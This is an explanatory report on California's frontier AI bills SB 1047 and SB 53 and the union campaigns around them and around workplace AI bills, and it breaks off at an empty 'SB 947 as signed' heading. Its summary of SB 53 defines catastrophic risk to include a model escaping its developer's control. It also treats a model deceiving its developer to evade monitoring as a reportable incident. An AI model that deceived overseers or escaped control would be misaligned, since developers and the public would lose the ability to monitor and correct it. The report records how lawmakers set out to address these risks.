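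*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which Senate Judiciary Committee staff wrote for the 2 April hearing, states that a "host of tech companies and labor organizations" supported the bill. Only one of the 41 names listed at the back is a union, the District Council of Iron Workers of the State of California and Vicinity. Most of the others are AI startups, investors, and research or student groups concerned with AI safety. *What is California's SB-1047?* (2024), a blog post from the end of August, repeats the phrase about labor organizations and adds the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce to the supporters.

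By the Assembly hearing on 18 June, the ironworkers were no longer on the list of supporters. SEIU's California state council was the only union among its 39 names. No union was on the opposition list at either hearing.

| Hearing | Unions in support | Unions opposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Senate Judiciary, 2 April 2024 | District Council of Iron Workers | None |
| Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection, 18 June 2024 | SEIU California | None |

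The ironworkers and four other groups dropped off the list between April and June, probably because they did not send the second committee a new letter. One of the four was the Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned on catastrophic AI risk for years and is unlikely to have lost interest. The ironworkers' absence therefore does not show that they changed their minds. Both lists would also omit any union that first wrote in July or August.

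The analyses also don't explain why either union supported the bill, and they quote the sponsors at length but not the unions. The ironworkers might have liked the bill's plan to build CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but that is a guess. SEIU's support is easier to trace, because news reports in September still counted it among the bill's main backers. The bill had become weaker by then. The June version required company officers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury and created a new state division to supervise them. Wiener dropped both provisions before the final vote, and some of the late amendments addressed complaints from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

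The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to its changes the next day. *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) gave an early Assembly count of 41 to 9. Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the final counts as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. The Senate had enough votes to override a veto, but the Assembly was six short.

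### The letter of 9 September

Committees heard the bill four times between April and July, and it went to the floor three times. Variety reported that SAG-AFTRA took no part in the debate while the bill was in the legislature, and that the union's first move was the letter to Newsom. Shane Gusman, the union's lobbyist in Sacramento, wrote the letter.

The Verge made the letter public two days later in *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill*, which printed it alongside letters from two women's groups. Gusman wrote that the bill would make developers test for and guard against disasters such as cyberattacks on infrastructure and the development of biological weapons. He added that people had used AI to make fake pornographic images of SAG-AFTRA members, and that others had stolen performers' likenesses. Policymakers therefore had a duty to protect "our members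 and the public", he wrote, and he called SB 1047 "a measured first step".

This argument has a gap, because SB 1047 would have done nothing about deepfakes. If someone had put an actress's face into a pornographic video in the summer of 2024, the software used would have fallen outside the bill, because by the Assembly staff's estimate no existing model was large enough to be covered. Even if a covered model had made the video, the harm to one woman, however bad, would not have counted as mass casualties or $500 million of damage. She also could not have sued under the bill. Her best remedy was AB 602, a California law that lets people sue over sexually explicit deepfakes, which the union had also campaigned for and Newsom had signed in 2019.

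Jeffrey Bennett, the union's general counsel, explained the connection better when he told Variety that the endorsement came from having "experienced firsthand the dangers of one aspect of AI". On this view, performers had seen companies release deepfake technology before anybody had worked out how to stop its abuse, and they had no reason to expect more care with stronger AI. That is a sensible reason to distrust the industry, but it is not evidence that a model could help someone make a weapon, and the letter offered no such evidence.

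Bennett praised the bill for targeting "only the incredibly powerful expensive systems" and asked why lawmakers shouldn't put basic safety protocols in place at that stage.

### The women's groups and the voice actors

The National Organization for Women (NOW), a feminist group with around 500,000 members, relied more on expert warnings than the performers did. Its president, Christian Nunes, wrote that the dangers AI experts described "would disproportionately fall on vulnerable groups, including women". She reminded Newsom of his record on reproductive rights and equal pay, and said this was one reason women had voted for him. In an interview with The Verge, she called the bill part of a wider effort to hold large technology companies accountable. NOW had already supported bans on nonconsensual deepfakes.

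Fund Her, a political committee that helps progressive women win office in California, made the argument closest to that of the AI safety groups. It wrote that there was a race to build "the first independent thinking AI" and that it would be too late for safety rules once it was built. Its founder, Valerie McGinty, compared AI with social media, where she thought governments had acted too late to protect children. Fund Her did not base its case on deepfakes or on harm its supporters had suffered.

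The Verge suggested that these groups saw "strategic value" in joining the coalition, since SB 1047 did not address their main concerns. The Verge pointed to other bills that did, such as the federal NO FAKES Act on unauthorized digital replicas.

The National Association of Voice Actors, an advocacy association that, unlike a union, does not bargain contracts, followed with a letter on 19 September (NAVA, 2024). Its president, Tim Friedlander, and a fellow of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, jointly asked Newsom to sign SB 1047 and AB 2013. AB 2013 requires AI developers to disclose information about their training data, which may include voice actors' recordings.

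The two signatories described only one AI harm in any detail, a fake campaign advertisement imitating Kamala Harris's voice. They did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and treated SB 1047 as one of a pair of bills on transparency and accountability. They called the bills "a negotiated and consensus based outcome", which overstated the agreement on SB 1047, since Google, Meta and OpenAI had all written to oppose it. Newsom signed the other bill, AB 2013.

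### The entertainers' letter of 24 September

On 24 September a group called Artists for Safe AI published an open letter to Newsom with more than 125 signatures, including those of J.J. Abrams, Shonda Rhimes, Jane Fonda, Ava DuVernay and Pedro Pascal. The signatories thanked the governor for signing two laws on digital replicas the week before. They said SB 1047, by contrast, was "not about protecting artists" but about protecting everyone. In passages that Deadline printed, they wrote that grave threats from AI "used to be the stuff of science fiction, but not anymore". As evidence, they cited a letter from over 110 current and former employees of AI companies, who warned of biological weapons and cyberattacks.

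Several of the union's leaders signed, including president Fran Drescher, chief negotiator Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, secretary-treasurer Joely Fisher, and 12 members of the national board, according to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill*. One of the 12, Sean Astin, also sent the governor his own long letter. He said SB 1047 was still needed after the replica laws because no other bill would regulate the largest language models.

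At least 11 members had already posted in support on social media, for varied reasons. Mark Ruffalo cited terrorist attacks, stolen jobs and deepfakes, according to the Daily Dot. The comedian Adam Conover dismissed much of the talk about a robot uprising as "fluff and BS and marketing", but said the billionaires running the industry were causing real risks. Jason George, a board member who had helped to negotiate the end of the 2023 actors' strike, called performers "the canaries in the coal mine" and compared Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google to warn about the technology, to Robert Oppenheimer.

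The bill's sponsors encouraged support through a web page, *Help spread the word!*, which asked creators and influencers to record short videos for Newsom and offered them talking points, a draft script and feedback. The page does not identify anyone who accepted the offer. An unnamed person in touch with the celebrities told The Verge that one of the signatories wrote the open letter, and that many of them had read the whole bill and had opinions about particular sections. Conover's remarks, at least, do not sound like a sponsor's script.

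### The bills the union wrote for its members

While SB 1047 was awaiting Newsom's decision, he also had before him two bills that SAG-AFTRA had worked on for months, AB 2602 and AB 1836. He signed both next to Drescher at the union's Los Angeles headquarters on 17 September.

AB 2602 deals with contracts that let a producer use a digital replica of a performer. The union's announcement and the press described it differently. SAG-AFTRA said the law bars such a clause unless it gives a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had a lawyer or a union. The Los Angeles Times in *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* described a narrower law. In its account a clause fails only if all three of these conditions hold:

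- The replica replaces work the performer could have done in person.
- The contract does not specify how the producer will use the replica.
- The performer had no legal or union representation.

The newspaper's version matches the statute, but the union's does not. If the lawyer for an actor's agent approved a vague clause, the clause would be void under the union's description but valid under the statute.

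AB 1836 requires the estate's consent before anyone uses a digital replica of a dead performer's voice or likeness, and removes earlier exemptions for films, television and other audiovisual works.

SAG-AFTRA did much more for these bills than for SB 1047. It sponsored both, according to Screen Daily, and helped draft AB 2602. When AB 1836 passed, the union issued a statement calling the pair "a legislative priority". Jodi Long, one of its vice presidents, testified at a Senate hearing, and Fisher lobbied the governor's office. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, opposed the bills, according to Inquirer's *Newsom signs bills to protect Hollywood actors from AI*.

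| | AB 2602 and AB 1836 | SB 1047 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Union's role in the legislature | Sponsor | None |
| Known lobbying by the union | Committee testimony and contact with the governor's office | A letter to the governor and a call on X for members' support |
| Main opponents | The studios' trade association | AI developers, investors and business groups |
| What members would gain | Control over digital replicas of themselves | The same protection as everybody else |
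| Outcome | Signed 17 September 2024 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 |

### Concern about safety, or part of the likeness campaign

There is a strong case that SAG-AFTRA's endorsement was an easy addition to its campaign on likeness rights. The union endorsed the bill after both houses had voted, when support took one letter. Gusman's main grievance was deepfakes, which the bill would not have covered. The Verge counted 18 other state and federal AI bills on the union's 2024 legislation tracker, most of them about replicas, deepfakes and copyright. Other Hollywood unions and companies took no position on SB 1047, so SAG-AFTRA could back it without a fight with the studios it bargains with, which it had not been able to do with its own bills.

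The union's talk of protecting the public does not prove much either, because it said similar things about narrow bills. When Newsom signed AB 602 on pornographic deepfakes, the union's president at the time, Gabrielle Carteris, said the technology could be "weaponized against any person", according to SAG-AFTRA. At the signing of the replica bills, Drescher said AI threatened "workers in all fields". The union regularly presents its members' problems as everybody's, so it could easily have done the same for SB 1047.

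But the likeness campaign does not explain why SAG-AFTRA backed SB 1047. According to The Verge, it was the first AI bill outside the entertainment industry that the union had supported. The union could have left the bill alone, as the other Hollywood unions did. Gusman also wrote to Newsom before Newsom had signed the two replica bills, which the union wanted most. Asking him to sign the most disputed AI bill of the year as well put those two at some risk.

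The entertainers' letter is the best evidence that the union's concern went beyond digital replicas. By 24 September the union had its two laws, and Newsom had made his doubts about SB 1047 plain at a Salesforce conference the week before. Leaders who cared only about replicas would have had good reason to stop there and keep the governor's goodwill for the next year. Instead, the union's president, chief negotiator, secretary-treasurer and 12 board members publicly pressed him to sign a bill he seemed likely to reject. Bennett's praise for the bill's focus on the most powerful systems also suggests a wider concern, because that feature has the least connection to deepfakes.

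This evidence is limited because the leaders signed the letter in their own names, not the union's. Nobody had asked SAG-AFTRA to give up anything for SB 1047, such as priority for AB 2602, so it is impossible to know how much the union valued the bill. The safest conclusion is that some of its leaders were sincerely worried about catastrophic risk, while the union as an organization treated the bill as a good cause that required very little of it. Those leaders may have shared the sponsors' aims even if the union itself supported the bill mostly for other reasons.

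### The veto

Newsom had said at the Salesforce event that he felt a "deep sense of responsibility" to address the more extreme concerns but worried about a "chilling effect", especially on open-source developers. He said he wanted California to keep its dominance of the industry, and he asked which of AI's risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. He was under pressure from his own party, since former House speaker Nancy Pelosi and eight other California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic had concluded that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

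In his veto message on 29 September, Newsom accepted that the threats were real but rejected the bill's approach. He wrote that any framework had to "keep pace with the technology itself". He thought that regulating only the largest and most expensive models would give the public a false sense of security, when smaller, specialized ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. Bennett, SAG-AFTRA's lawyer, had liked the focus on expensive systems, which he saw as a moderate approach that left everybody else alone.

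Newsom's objection has some merit, because a law with a computing threshold misses any dangerous model below it. The June committee staff had already conceded that a model a tenth of the size might one day be capable of critical harm. But the bill would have let a state agency lower the threshold each year, although the $100 million cost test would have stayed. A bill that covered smaller models would also have reached the startups and open-source developers Newsom said he wanted to protect.

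Newsom promised to convene experts and keep working on the issue the following year, when Wiener introduced a narrower successor, SB 53. The legislature did not override the veto. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a public record of the bill's progress, ends by listing the Senate's consideration of the veto as "pending".

Before the veto, the person in touch with the celebrities told The Verge that some of them felt Newsom had "played them". They suspected that he had signed the replica bills with so much fanfare to make people think he had dealt with AI, and would then veto "the big one". Others still trusted him.

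SAG-AFTRA does not appear to have publicly protested the veto. Variety's report on it quotes Bennett and Gusman on why the union backed the bill, but includes no comment from either on the veto itself. In October 2025, with Astin now its president, the union again praised Newsom, this time for signing SB 683, another law on performers' likenesses, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action ‘Against AI Abuse’*.

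## SB 53 and the unions that backed it, 2025

Newsom signed Wiener's second frontier bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the first, SB 1047. The new law requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have, and mostly makes them publish safety plans and follow them. Three labor organizations registered support for SB 53. SEIU California and the ironworkers' district council had also backed SB 1047, but the California Federation of Labor Unions had not.

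SB 53 also adds a chapter to the Labor Code that protects people who report dangers at AI companies. One would expect unions to care most about this chapter, but it covers few workers, and a late amendment removed contractors from it.

### From the veto to a narrower bill

After the veto, Newsom set up the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. In their final report, published in June 2025, they recommended that developers disclose how they manage risks and report serious incidents, and that the state strengthen protection for whistleblowers. They compared AI companies with the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused cancer and hid it. They also wanted outsiders to evaluate models, because companies can disclose only the risks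 they know about.

Wiener had started work on SB 53 before the report came out. The version that Senate committees heard in the spring contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster he had proposed in SB 1047. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for the hearing on 8 April, lists no opposition, and the Senate passed the bill 37 to 0. On 8 July Wiener added requirements for safety plans, public reports on new models and incident reporting, and industry groups began to object.

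Amendments first made the bill stricter, then weaker. At a hearing on 16 July, Wiener agreed to require annual outside audits from 2030, to set penalties of up to $10 million for repeated serious violations, and to lower the number of victims that made a risk catastrophic from 100 to 50. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) defended the audits by noting that teachers don't let students grade their own exams. Over the next seven weeks, further amendments removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) and written for a hearing on 11 September, called the bill "very light-touch".

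The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). None of the bill's three sponsors was a union. Encode and Economic Security California Action had also sponsored SB 1047, and the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only lukewarm approval, registered its support for SB 53 and told the committee that the bill relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts".

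### What developers must do

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning by the same developer counts toward the total. The bill drops SB 1047's $100 million cost test and adds a test of company size that determines how many duties apply. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

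| Rule | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model | No | Yes |
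| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| Face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

SB 53 also imposes duties on smaller frontier developers, but its penalty clause covers only large ones, so the act itself sets no fine for a smaller company that conceals an incident.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed the bill's company-size test, arguing that a small company can build a dangerous model. They cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example and quoted a warning in the working group's own report against thresholds based on company size. The legislature conceded in the bill's findings that smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks that require another law. Starting in 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every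 year, but only the legislature can make them.

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- It gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
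- With no meaningful human oversight, it carried out a cyberattack or did something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It escaped the control of its developer or user.

The safety framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it uses outside testers. The company decides what to say about each. If a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test every model for knowledge of pathogens, then skips the test to meet a release date, it breaks the law. Skipping the test would have been legal if the developer had never made the promise. It can also drop the promise, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. These rules give companies some incentive to promise little, but they also make previously voluntary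 promises enforceable.

Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Incidents are reportable only if they have already caused harm, except when a model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The theft of a model, for example, counts only if somebody dies or is hurt as a result, whereas SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft itself within 72 hours.

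Only the attorney general can seek the penalties. The maximum for one violation is $1 million, about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that just meets the revenue test. The business groups thought this excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked unsuccessfully for 60 days to correct mistakes before any penalty. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gave 1 January 2026 as the date the duties would start.

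SB 53 gives unions a formal role only in planning CalCompute, a computing cluster. The speaker of the Assembly appoints three of the planning consortium's 14 unpaid members from "impacted workforce labor organizations". The consortium's report, due by 1 January 2027, must also recommend how the cluster can use the state's existing public employees. None of this takes effect until the legislature provides the money, and the consortium has no authority over frontier developers.

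### Which unions registered support, and when

The earliest list of SB 53's supporters includes no unions. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the list as part of the analysis for the bill's first Senate committee.

| Hearing | Labor organizations in support | Names on the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Senate Governmental Organization, before 8 April | None | 12 |
| Senate Judiciary, 8 April | None | 16 |
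| Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection, 16 July | SEIU California; District Council of Iron Workers | 40 |
| Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection, 11 September | The same two; California Federation of Labor Unions | 56 |

Encode appears three times under slightly different names on each of the last two lists. No union opposed the bill at any of these hearings.

The federation is the most significant addition because it is the AFL-CIO's state body and was not on the 2024 committee lists for SB 1047. It registered its support between the two Assembly hearings, while business groups were pressing for cuts.

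The analyses don't include what the three organizations said about the bill. Staff quoted the sponsors, Anthropic and the trade groups at length, and summed up the rest in September as "a large coalition of civil society, labor, AI safety groups". The timing doesn't reveal much about motives either. SEIU and the ironworkers signed up between April and mid-July, and Wiener added the safety plans on 8 July, so either union could have backed the bill when it covered only whistleblowers and CalCompute. SEIU represents public employees, who might gain from a public computing cluster, but that is a guess, as it was for the ironworkers in 2024.

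SAG-AFTRA, which did more than any other union to publicize SB 1047, is on none of the four lists. This is weak evidence of indifference, because the committee record would not include a late letter to Newsom like the one the union sent in 2024. Its absence does show that it did not join the campaign early, though it had a year to do so.

Committee staff warned that some advocates on the September list might not have had time to update their positions, because the last amendments had gone into print only late the week before. At least two of the groups listed, Oakland Privacy and the Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, later criticized the final text. The list therefore does not show that the unions on it accepted the last amendments' changes to the whistleblower clauses.

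### What the whistleblower clauses protect

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, already protected employees who reported what they reasonably believed was a violation of the law. The sponsors argued that this law worked in older industries, where a safety hazard usually breaks some regulation, but that hardly any rules applied to AI companies. A company could fire an engineer for reporting a serious danger that broke no law, and her contract might also forbid her to talk about it. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies replied that existing law was good enough and that a special rule for one industry would cause confusion.

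SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act. The danger can come from any general-purpose model the company develops, even one below the computing threshold.

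A covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, her superiors, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. This section of the law does not mention journalists or unions. The developer must not punish her or use a contract to silence her, and it must inform covered employees of their rights. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported monthly updates, and share the complaints every quarter with officers and directors, excluding any accused of wrongdoing.

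An employee who sues for retaliation must show that her report probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway. A judge can grant a temporary injunction while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would discourage her colleagues from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the injunction. The section provides for attorney's fees and injunctions but does not mention damages. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) advises employers that covered employees may also pursue damages. The $1 million penalty does not seem to apply to retaliation, because the penalty clause does not list it as a violation.

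The sharpest critics think SB 53 gives whistleblowers almost no real protection. In December 2025 the San Francisco Public Press reported that the law protects whistleblowers only after harm has occurred, unless they correctly predict a catastrophe. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy told the newspaper that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a problem would cause.

The statute's text does not support the strongest version of this criticism. The newspaper relies on the definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires that somebody has been hurt, but the statute uses that definition to determine which jobs are covered. A covered employee may report her company's activities if she has reasonable cause to believe they "pose" a danger. She can also report a breach of the act that has harmed nobody, such as a false statement in a safety framework. Wiener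 told the Public Press that he thought the law covered reports before or after harm, and he seems to be right about this.

The critics are right that SB 53 sets a high bar for protecting whistleblowers. An employee who expects a model to contribute to a dozen deaths has no protection under the new section if the company has followed its framework and broken no other rule. By contrast, laws for aviation, railroads and car makers protect reports of ordinary safety hazards, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

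Section 1102.5 still protects the rest of the staff at an AI company, and SB 53 confirms that it covers reports of violations of the new act. A payroll clerk is therefore protected if she reports that her employer lied in its safety framework, because the lie is now illegal. She has no right to the anonymous channel, and the new section does not protect her if she reports a danger that breaks no law.

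### How contractors lost their protection

The July text had a broader definition, which covered employees in general as well as independent contractors, freelancers, people employed by a labor contractor and board members, provided their work involved catastrophic risk. It also barred developers from silencing outside firms that helped them assess such risks. The Public Press found that amendments made between 2 and 5 September removed this protection. Committee staff noted for the hearing six days later that, as a result, outside auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, would have no protection.

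The Chamber of Commerce had objected to the July definition because calling contractors "employees" might lead to disputes over whether companies had misclassified their staff as contractors, an issue unions have fought over for years. The Chamber suggested a new term, "covered person", that would include both employees and contractors. It also raised concerns about abuse and trade secrets in its letter, so it was hardly enthusiastic about broad protection. Even so, the final text went further than the Chamber had suggested.

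Nobody has publicly explained who asked for the change. Wiener said soon after the bill passed that he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. The Senate Rules Committee gave the newspaper letters from supporters and opponents but withheld any direct communication with Wiener. His staff confirmed that he had held discussions with TechNet, a trade group, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". The published accounts do not cover whether any union objected, although deciding which workers to protect was closer to the unions' expertise than anything else in the bill.

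Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a sponsor of the bill, defended the narrower coverage. He said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm whistleblowers could do by revealing proprietary information. If the law protected too many people, he argued, a very large number "might take advantage of this in an unfair way to the companies." The sponsors wanted to protect the public without exposing the laboratories' trade secrets.

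Gandhi's worry about trade secrets is not very convincing, because the law protects only reports made to the authorities or inside the company. The state must withhold these reports from public records requests and consider trade secrets before sharing them. The burden of proof is a better argument for leaving out contractors. An employer that fired someone for poor work would face a hard case if that person had recently made a report, and covering thousands of contractors would lead to more such cases. But a court could dismiss weak claims, and the legislature could have lowered employers' burden of proof in contractor cases instead of leaving contractors out. Gandhi's own organization had supported SB 1047, which covered contractors and unpaid advisers.

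### Three workers under the law

Suppose a safety researcher employed by a large developer tests whether models can help people make biological weapons. She finds that a new model can, and her managers plan to release it anyway. She is a covered employee because assessing this risk is her job. She can use the anonymous channel, complain to her manager or call the attorney general's hotline. If the company fires her, she can ask a judge for an injunction and sue under burden-of-proof rules that largely favor her. If she goes to a newspaper first, the new section does not protect her.

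A second worker does similar tests on the same model from home for a staffing agency. While recording its answers to dangerous questions, she notices that its refusals fail in Spanish. The July text would probably have protected her, since it covered labor contractors' employees if their work involved catastrophic risk. The enacted text covers only employees, and its ban on retaliation binds the frontier developer, not her agency. If the developer tells the agency to end her assignment, she has no claim under the new section unless she can persuade a court that she was the developer's employee.

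Section 1102.5 might protect a contract worker from her own agency if she reported a violation of the law, but it is unclear whether she could use it against the developer. Like any member of the public, she can also report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. But the office doesn't have to read her report, and SB 53 would not protect her for sending it. Most contracted data workers were outside even the July definition, because work such as labeling photographs of street signs does not involve assessing catastrophic risk.

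The third worker packs boxes in a warehouse, where software built on a frontier model sets her quota and sends her a warning whenever she falls behind. SB 53 gives her employer no duties because it isn't a frontier developer. The company that trained the model has to publish a safety framework, but the framework is about mass casualties, not injuries like her sore back, so she gains nothing from the law.

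This would still be true if a large retailer owned the warehouse and also trained frontier models. The retailer would be a frontier developer, but a worker who packs boxes would not be responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. If the pace is unsafe, she can complain under section 6310 of the Labor Code, which already protected people who report dangerous working conditions. The workplace bills that unions pursued in the same session addressed her problem more directly.

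| Worker | July 2025 text | Enacted text | Protection she had already |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety researcher on staff | Protected | Protected | Section 1102.5, for reporting violations of the law |
| Contracted tester of dangerous capabilities | Probably protected | Not protected | Possibly section 1102.5, against her agency |
| Warehouse employee managed by software | Not protected | Not protected | Sections 1102.5 and 6310 |

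Only the researcher gains a new right. SEIU's home care workers and janitors are in much the same position as the packer, as are the ironworkers. So unless their unions misread SB 53, they did not back it to gain legal rights for their own members. They may have wanted the public protection it offers, the seats on the CalCompute consortium, or good relations with Wiener and the sponsors.

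## The workplace AI bills California unions pursued, 2025 and 2026

In the same session as SB 53, the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", to help workers managed by software, such as warehouse packers who receive automated warnings. SB 53 did nothing for these workers. Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October 2025, two weeks after he signed SB 53. The unions spent much of 2026 pressing him to accept a successor, SB 947, and he signed it on 30 September with several related bills.

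### What SB 7 required of employers

Sen. Jerry McNerney introduced SB 7 in December 2024 to regulate "automated decision systems", meaning software that uses machine learning or statistics to produce a score, classification or recommendation that assists or replaces a person's judgment. By the following summer the Teamsters had joined the federation as a co-sponsor, according to *Employment* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a 16 July hearing.

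The bill was at its strongest around then. It would have required employers to give workers 30 days' notice before using such a system for almost any decision about their jobs. Employers could not have relied primarily on software to discipline or fire workers, or to "deactivate" gig workers by closing their accounts, and a human would have had to investigate each case. Workers could have appealed to someone who had not made the decision, and an employer that lost would have had 21 business days to give the worker's job back. The bill would also have banned software that predicts workers' behavior or personality, and let workers sue.

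Assembly amendments removed much of this. The Senate Rules Committee's *Employment*, a staff analysis written after the veto, lists the appeals, the ban on predictions and the right to sue among the provisions removed. LegiScan's *Employment* (2025) dates the last two sets of amendments to 2 and 5 September, the same few days in which contractors lost their protection under SB 53. The cuts were so hasty that the bill still required employers to tell workers about a right to correct their data, although the amendments had removed that right.

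The version that passed kept the advance notice. It also barred employers from relying solely on software to fire or discipline workers, and it let workers request a copy of the data behind such a decision. The Assembly approved it 45 to 17 and the Senate 28 to 9.

The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, supported by TechNet, the trade group that also lobbied on SB 53, and by associations of landlords and local governments. Local governments objected partly because SB 7 also covered them as employers. The Assembly's fiscal staff calculated that if ten state agencies each needed two more employees to comply, it would cost the state $3 million a year.

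On 3 October, 37 organizations wrote to Newsom asking him to sign. Their letter, which the digital rights group EFF (2025) posted, describes Amazon delivery drivers who reported losing their work because of traffic jams or locked apartment complexes, and nurses whom staffing apps cut off for missing shifts when they were sick.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom wrote that he shared McNerney's concern about unregulated automated decisions. But he said the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools" and failed to deal directly with misuse, HR Dive reported. He also called its restrictions too broad.

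His complaint about notices is fair. A café that used an app to suggest shifts would have had to give its staff written notice a month ahead, keep a list of its systems and describe the data the app used. His complaint about misuse is weaker, because SB 7 would have banned firing someone based solely on an automated system's output, which is a clear misuse.

The veto of SB 7 looks odd beside SB 53, which also consists largely of disclosure rules. The likely difference is that SB 53 applies to a handful of developers, one of which had endorsed it, whereas SB 7 would have applied to nearly every employer in the state that manages people with software. The Senate had the 27 votes for an override, but the Assembly vote was nine short of the 54 needed, and the veto stood.

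### The campaign of 2026

The unions responded by warning Newsom that their members might not work for his next campaign. On 4 February 2026 Lorena Gonzalez, the federation's president and a former Assembly member, held a news conference near the Capitol with Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO and the heads of four other state federations, some from states that have or want early presidential primaries. Gonzalez told reporters that union members would have little motivation "to walk precincts" for a candidate who ignored what was taking their jobs, according to CalMatters' *Union leaders have a message for Newsom* (2026).

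Shuler called AI "the most urgent issue" facing workers. Gonzalez also complained about who got into the room. Everyone the governor brought together to discuss AI, she said, represented AI companies or technology lobbyists. The Los Angeles Times' *Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom, California lawmakers* (2026) describes a package of three bills that the federation was sponsoring, all about workplaces:

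- SB 947 required human oversight when software was the grounds for discipline or firing.
- SB 951 required 90 days' notice before AI-related layoffs.
- AB 1331, "No bosses in the bathroom", limited surveillance in private areas at work.

Newsom had reasons to resist. The state expected an $18 billion deficit and relied increasingly on tax revenue from AI. Julie Salley, a consultant to the Assembly's privacy committee, told students that she would not want to be the governor who caused a recession while preparing to run for federal office. Newsom's spokesperson replied to the unions that no governor had done more to regulate AI in a way that protects workers.

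By the end of August, nine AI bills sponsored by the federation, the Teamsters, the communications workers or the nurses had reached Governor Newsom. On the Friday before Labor Day, union leaders gathered in downtown San Francisco to ask him to sign all nine. One speaker, Nicolle Pillion, answers patients' calls for a large hospital. She said that emotion recognition software monitored her calls, told her she lacked empathy and sent pop-ups telling her to change how she sounded, according to CBS News' *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections*.

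In the same report, Michael Bernick, a former head of the state's employment department, said recent data showed no significant effect of AI on jobs in California overall. His point is relevant to laws about mass layoffs but not very relevant to Pillion, who still had a job.

Shuler also wrote to Newsom in September and called the nine bills "a floor to protect workers", according to the Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026), which reprinted a CalMatters story. Newsom signed five of them on 30 September, the last day he could, according to a California Federation of Labor Unions release (2026). His announcement left out two others for health care workers. One would have stopped companies from replacing mental health workers with AI, and the other protected staff who refuse to follow an AI recommendation.

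The threat's effect is unclear. The bill left out the advance notices Newsom had objected to, so he might have signed it without the threat.

### SB 947 as signed

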